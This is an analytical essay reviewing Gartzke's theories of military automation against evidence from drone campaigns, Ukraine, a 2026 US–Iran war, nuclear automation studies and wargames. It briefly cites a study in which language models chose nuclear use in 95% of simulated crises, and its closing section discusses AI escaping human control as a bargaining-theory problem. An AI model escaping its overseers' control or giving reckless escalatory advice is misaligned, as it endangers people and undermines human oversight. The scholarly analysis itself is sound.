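In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) studied the American drone campaign in Pakistan and found that strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, which counts against the common view that drones create terrorists by killing innocent people. They argue that the strikes encouraged militants to move their operations into cities, and that the militants turned to attacking civilians there because they did not know the area and the government was stronger.

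Walsh's 2018 chapter, which drew on an earlier draft of the study, also suggested a more deliberate motive. Most of these groups could not reach the United States, but they could hurt Pakistan, whose government was sharing intelligence for the strikes and might stop if the attacks did enough damage. Under either explanation, the victims were Pakistani. This fits Gartzke's prediction that weaker opponents will attack a technological power's allies, but it is not evidence that they will kill the power's own citizens to make it leave.

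Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) had earlier reached a more favorable view of drones in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*. They tracked the seven districts of the tribal areas near the Afghan border week by week from January 2007 to September 2011, controlling for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected every district in the same week. They also assumed that the exact week of a strike depended partly on chance, because clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule could delay it.

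A district suffered 0.88 militant attacks in an average week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. In the model, one more strike was also associated with a fall in the number of people killed or injured, from 2.77 a week to 1.73, though Johnston and Sarbahi thought this probably overstated what drones could achieve. They could not show that the benefits lasted beyond the week of the strike.

Johnston and Sarbahi looked for displaced violence up to 150 kilometers away and found no clear sign of it. But Walsh finds that attacks increased in major cities far from the tribal areas, and Karachi and Lahore are well beyond that range. Militants would also need more than a week to move to a city and organize an attack. Both studies could be right about the places and periods they examined.

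Other research casts doubt on the idea that drones increased terrorism overall. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore linked the drone program in Pakistan to nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 a month in the year before. They attribute much of the drop to militants' fear of drones, which kept them from moving or communicating freely. That would also have given militants a strong reason to leave, as Gartzke and Walsh suppose. Mazhar (2016), in *Do remotely piloted aerial vehicles make terrorism more costly for terrorists?*, found that strikes in Pakistan between 2008 and 2013 reduced terrorism overall. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied all 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and found that the programs were associated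 with significantly less terrorism.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all this work, because governments send drones where militants are already active. In Pakistan, militant attacks had begun to rise sharply before the United States stepped up its drone strikes. Drones most likely reduced violence where they flew and pushed some of it into the cities.

### Machines and casualties in Ukraine

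Both sides in Ukraine have used huge numbers of drones, and the war has still been bloody. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024. By mid-2025 British defense officials estimated that Russia alone had suffered about a million killed and wounded, and Ukrainian officials attributed most casualties at the front to drones.

This does not refute Gartzke, because the drones had not replaced the soldiers. They did much of the work of artillery shells and scout planes, while infantry still held the front line and many drone operators worked within a few miles of it. Gartzke expected any people left on a partly automated battlefield to be especially attractive targets. But the war shows that more machines do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. His forecast of frequent wars with few deaths depends on machines taking over the jobs that still put people in danger.

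Ukraine has sent long-range drones against Russian refineries and arms factories, which fits Gartzke's view that wars between robots will depend on industry. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukrainian power stations and cities. United Nations monitors found that in January 2025 short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon, even though drone operators can usually see their targets. Gartzke was right that precision alone doesn't protect civilians. His explanation for attacks on civilians fits less well, since Russia attacked them even while it had hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers to fight.

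### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was closer to Gartzke's one-sided case, although piloted aircraft and missiles did much of what he had imagined robots doing. According to Kelanic (2026) in *A security dilemma made worse*, a critical account published by Defense Priorities, airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the surrender or popular uprising that the Trump administration apparently expected did not happen.

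A ceasefire on April 8 and a memorandum on June 17 failed to end the war, and by July the two sides were exchanging strikes every night. After the United States bombed Iran's Larak Island in late August, Responsible Statecraft's *New US strikes on Iran may restart war Trump wants to freeze* (2026) suggested that President Trump might want a low-level conflict until after the midterm elections. This closely resembles the indecisive fighting that Gartzke predicted.

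Iran struck back at targets in at least 13 countries and may have hit as many as 20 US installations. In his one-sided case, Gartzke assumes that the weaker side has no such machines, but Iran had plenty of drones and missiles. In *The way to avoid a war next time is to act*, Gartzke (2024) had already discussed a deadly Iranian drone attack on an American base in Jordan.

Iran's most effective move was against trade. It hit at least 22 merchant ships and suppressed traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of the world's supply. In the June memorandum, Trump agreed to end a naval blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and unfreeze Iranian assets if Iran reopened the strait and resumed nuclear talks. Iran won these terms mainly through economic pressure, though the deal lasted only about three weeks. Gartzke had argued in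 2019 that war needs the prospect of human casualties to be highly coercive, but Iran imposed heavy economic costs on a distant enemy without killing many of its people.

Machines and munitions were also harder to replace than his argument assumes. In the first four days, American and allied forces fired more Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming weapons, than Ukraine had received in the previous four years. Kelanic warns that the United States may be less prepared for other wars for years to come. A government running out of interceptors has a reason to stop fighting even if few of its people have died.

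By early August, Iranian attacks had killed at least 18 American service members, as many as died in Mogadishu, and wounded more than 600. Clinton withdrew US troops from Somalia after losses on that scale, but Trump kept fighting. The number of deaths a government will accept depends on what it thinks is at stake and what its leader would lose by backing down.

In a July opinion piece, *America's 'Cult of the Offensive'* (2026), Gartzke wrote that the United States could not win its war with Iran, that Trump could not accept defeat, and that Iran was clearly more committed to the fight. In a second piece in late August, *Why 'Mowing the Lawn' Isn't a Winning Strategy for the Iran War* (2026), he argued that Iran's leaders could read American opinion polls and had chosen to "go after American resolve, rather than confronting U.S. capabilities." They equated defeat with the end of their regime,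 so they cared more about avoiding it than Americans cared about winning.

Other analysts had said much the same near the start of the war. In March, Chatham House's *The contest of will between Trump and Iran* (2026) described Iran as playing for time because it could never do enough military damage to make Trump stop. Gartzke's case in these pieces rests on resolve and public opinion, and any link to automation is an inference from his 2019 article. Iran had attacked tankers in the Gulf during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when both armies relied on masses of soldiers, and it would probably have done so again whether its enemy fought with robots or soldiers.

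## AI, deterrence and escalation

Gartzke has written far more about machines that keep soldiers out of danger than about machines that make decisions. His most direct statements about AI come from an undated slide deck subtitled "Perils for Popular Rule in the Age of AI" and a January 2020 talk in a speaker series for American defense planners. He appears to have published little explicitly about AI since then, and his 2026 opinion pieces are about Iran.

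In *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke describes military automation as a combination of AI and machinery that lets governments, and even armed groups, start removing people from combat. AI matters to him because it could begin to replace human thinking on the battlefield, as earlier machines replaced muscle. In his talk, he said this replacement was still far from complete because war takes a great deal of thought. He also reminded planners that human motives change more slowly than tools do.

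Gartzke uses "automation" for machines that work quite differently. The operator of a remotely piloted drone picks the target from somewhere safe. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without an operator. When AI is used only to advise commanders, for example by sifting intelligence or recommending a response, commanders still decide and soldiers still fight.

Gartzke's argument that lower risk to soldiers leads to more fighting applies to both drones and autonomous weapons, because both keep their owner's soldiers away from the battle. His arguments about occupation and repression mostly depend on machines being autonomous. A remote operator is safe but still has to be trained, paid and trusted, so an army of remotely piloted machines would save lives but far less labor than an autonomous one.

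Only Gartzke's older theory, about private information, applies to AI advisers, because they don't keep anyone out of danger. Good advice could make two rivals' estimates of who would win more similar, but advice based on secret data could make them differ more. The advice could also be reckless. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. A simulation cannot show whether a real leader would follow the models' advice.

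### Putting soldiers at risk, or giving up the choice

The American promise to defend West Germany was believable partly because American troops stationed there were risking their lives. Gartzke argued in 2019 that a government risking only machines shows little resolve. Together, these points imply that NATO could make its promise to defend the Baltic states less believable by replacing its soldiers there with robots, even if the robots fought better. Gartzke does not make this argument about allies himself.

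The inference has limits. Gartzke accepts that losing anything valuable can reveal resolve, although states buy robots so that losses will hurt less. A strong robot force might also have less need to show resolve, because an attacker who expects the robots to stop it at the border has no reason to consider whether Washington would retaliate for their loss. The problem is greatest for small forces whose main purpose is to show commitment.

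Automation can also make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, start from an old problem with nuclear threats, which is that the other side may assume a leader is bluffing because attacking another nuclear power is close to suicide. A computer programmed to launch does not weigh the consequences unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

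The Soviet Union built a partial version, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation. In an August essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a state could instead use an automated system to protect a conquest.

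Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack. They presented the scenario to two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs).

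| Respondents | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for military action |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear effect |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear effect; about 39% in both versions | 9 points lower |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported action in each version.

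The results for MPs do not fit the theory well. It holds that people back down because they find an automated threat more credible, but the MPs became less willing to act even though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite when explaining to voters why they backed down. The study did not test either explanation.

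Respondents in the surveys also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this harder to prove. Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works because the other driver sees it happen, but outsiders can't easily see what software will do or whether someone can still turn it off. Gartzke's work on private information gives good reason to expect real automated threats to be less convincing than the ones in the surveys.

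Gartzke's view of robots is compatible with Schwartz and Horowitz's argument because a government can make a commitment credible either by risking a loss or by giving up the option to back down. Stationing soldiers on a border puts their lives at risk, while an automatic launcher removes the government's choice to hold back. A remotely piloted drone adds little credibility because its owner can easily accept its loss and remains free not to respond. An autonomous weapon could make a commitment more credible, but only if its owner could not call it off, which would also prevent the owner from stopping a mistake.

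### Small clashes and larger wars

Gartzke expects automation to produce more gray zone conflict, meaning hostile action below the level of open war. He expects rivals to use drones almost continuously to wear each other down, and leaders to risk a wider war to make the other side back down. One side would usually do so, "but not always". In his slides, he predicts small wars between strong and weak states and undeclared or limited wars between equals.

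The best evidence on what happens after such a clash points toward restraint. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbor, Katunia. A Katunian missile had just shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

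All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and two were prepared to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed strikes. They chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force, and some members joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. These teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

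Only seven teams took part, but the split was unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This helps to answer the objection that deaths alone explain the wargame results, since the wargames compared four deaths with none. Russia's behavior in 2015 fits the same pattern. It took no visible action when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in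 Syria.

This is good evidence that not every drone clash is likely to lead to war, but it does not settle Gartzke's concern. Lin-Greenberg studied how a country reacts when it loses a machine, not when a machine kills its people. The teams faced no live opponent and, unlike real presidents, had no voters to think about. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg also found that people may be more willing to shoot down drones because they expect a mild response.

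More frequent clashes can cancel out the benefit of each one being less likely to escalate. Suppose crewed aircraft cause ten clashes a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war that year is about 18%. If drones cause fifty clashes, each with only a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one war rises to about 22%. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and Gartzke calls the overall effect uncertain in his slides when one side has the technology and the other doesn't.

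### Speed, error and fear of a first strike

In Gartzke's account, leaders take risks on purpose and sometimes misjudge them. Others worry more that machines will act wrongly, or too quickly for anyone to make a sensible choice. Lin-Greenberg's teams reached their restrained decisions by talking for half an hour. An autonomous escort that returned fire at once could start a larger fight before such a discussion began.

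In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) examines the nuclear version of this problem. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Horowitz fears that a future officer might trust better software too much, which is called automation bias. In one experiment he cites, people monitoring events with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it.

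If conventional war becomes so fast that a government fears losing before it has time to think, it may give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as it receives a warning. But Horowitz also thinks AI could help, because software that recognized a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide. He adds that armed forces have strong reasons to reject systems that do not work.

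He argues that a state's choices depend most on its confidence that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A confident state has little reason to accept an unreliable machine for the sake of speed. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to do so. Horowitz thinks the same logic could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, since Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States.

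One state's AI can lead another state to make more dangerous choices. If American software became good at finding mobile missiles or submarines, a weaker rival might automate its launch system in response. To destroy those weapons, the attacker would also have to track and hit many moving targets at almost the same time, but the rival might act on its fears well before such an attack was practical.

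The weak state in Gartzke and Lindsay's example of nuclear hacking was too confident, whereas Horowitz's weak state is afraid because it knows or suspects that it is vulnerable, so in principle that state could make concessions. Bargaining theory is little help with an accidental launch, however, because nobody chose the launch over a deal.

Horowitz acknowledges that states have put too little AI into their nuclear systems for anyone to test these claims. He also says that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options in a conflict, which makes the automated threats he studied with Schwartz less attractive. France, China, Britain and the United States have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. A leader who felt close to losing everything might also value control less.

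### Occupation abroad and repression at home

Gartzke's broadest claim about AI is that cheap machines that patrol the streets could make colonial rule attractive again. A state can make what it wants, buy it or take it. He argues that colonial rule became unattractive partly because controlling a hostile population took so many people, while rich economies could buy what they needed. In his slides, he predicts a "second colonialist era" in which advanced states occupy countries mainly for strategic reasons, and he lists Iraq and Saudi Arabia as possible targets.

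Machines could make patrols cheaper, but an occupier also has to find out who is fighting it, settle disputes and persuade some local people to cooperate. Gartzke's example is Israel's use of remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders, which is a much simpler task. Even a cheap occupation must bring some benefit, and Gartzke argues in the same article that advanced economies gain little from conquest. The attacks on civilians that he expects in response would also offset some of the savings from using machines. Machines might prolong a few strategic occupations, but states would need much stronger reasons to want territory for a new colonial age to begin.

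Gartzke argues that democracy rests partly on a bargain: governments share power because repressing people is expensive and because those people are useful as workers and soldiers. AI surveillance, automated interrogation and robot police would make repression cheaper at the same time as machines made people less useful. In the 2019 article he called this idea "highly speculative".

Gartzke uses two simple models to argue that automation weakens democracy by making repression cheaper. In one, a government takes as much wealth as it can, shares it with the supporters it needs and represses everyone else. Democracy survives when repression costs more than it brings in, or when the wealth is hard to seize. In the other, people differ in what they want from politics, and those with extreme views rebel if rebellion is easy enough.

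Britain stopped conscripting in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies, so democracy does not require a mass army. But governments still need soldiers and police who will obey. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A robot force would have no soldiers on the spot who could refuse such an order. Horowitz similarly argues that autocrats could let a few loyal people control large robotic units and so depend less on troops they distrust.

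Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, because a government cannot easily force people to have good ideas and has to reward them instead. AI that does such work narrows this exception and could leave many people with less bargaining power, even if robots are never used against them.

Gartzke assumes that machines help governments more than their opponents, although he notes in his slides that armed groups can use them too. He also treats the government as a single actor, but in an established democracy, anyone who wanted to use machines against the public would first have to get past courts, legislators and rival politicians. Lower costs alone do not explain how they would do that. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that autocracies will be harder to overthrow than to the claim that democracies will fall.

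### What AI needs and war often lacks

All of this depends on how well AI works in conflict. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) was skeptical, arguing that AI makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgment more valuable. Businesses can collect millions of similar examples and decide exactly what they want to predict, but wars are rare, enemies try to deceive each other, and governments often disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

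Lindsay drew on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, and that the enemy could change its weapons or decoys that day. Programmers often repair military software in the field, but this war might last only 30 to 90 minutes.

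Lindsay joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away "and it always will be". That kind of skepticism has been a poor guide to progress in AI itself. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected that AI would take about 45 years to become able to do mathematical research, and it took less than ten. By June 2026, when Scharre and Depp returned to the subject of AI in nuclear command in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, armed forces were building AI into more and more of their systems. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator, and years of combat video have given developers the kind of data that Lindsay thought war seldom supplied.

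His distinction between prediction and judgment has held up better. Following a vehicle is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, unlike deciding whether an enemy is about to give in. In spring 2026, Horowitz still said that large-scale use of military AI, as opposed to experiments, was at a very early stage.

Lindsay also expected AI to work best in settings with stable rules and plenty of records. That makes Gartzke's fears about repression more plausible than his forecast of occupation. A government usually has identity records, cameras and phone data for its own population but may have very little of this in a country it has just invaded.

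### AI outside human control

Gartzke does not address AI that escapes human control in his slides or his 2019 article, and the organizers' summary of his 2020 talk does not mention it. The article mentions *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* only to contrast their stories of people fighting machines with his question about machines fighting each other. His predictions all assume that the machines do what their owners want. If they did not, a rival could infer much less from an owner's resolve about what the owner's forces would do.

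Bargaining theory could be extended to such a system, because an AI that was quickly becoming more powerful would, like a rising state, have trouble making a believable promise of restraint. A related idea, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is that states' pursuit of superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites this idea as an example of hype. Whether or not the danger is exaggerated, it is a commitment problem caused by a rapid shift in power. Gartzke considered wars of that kind rare, so Powell's work is a better starting point for studying this danger.
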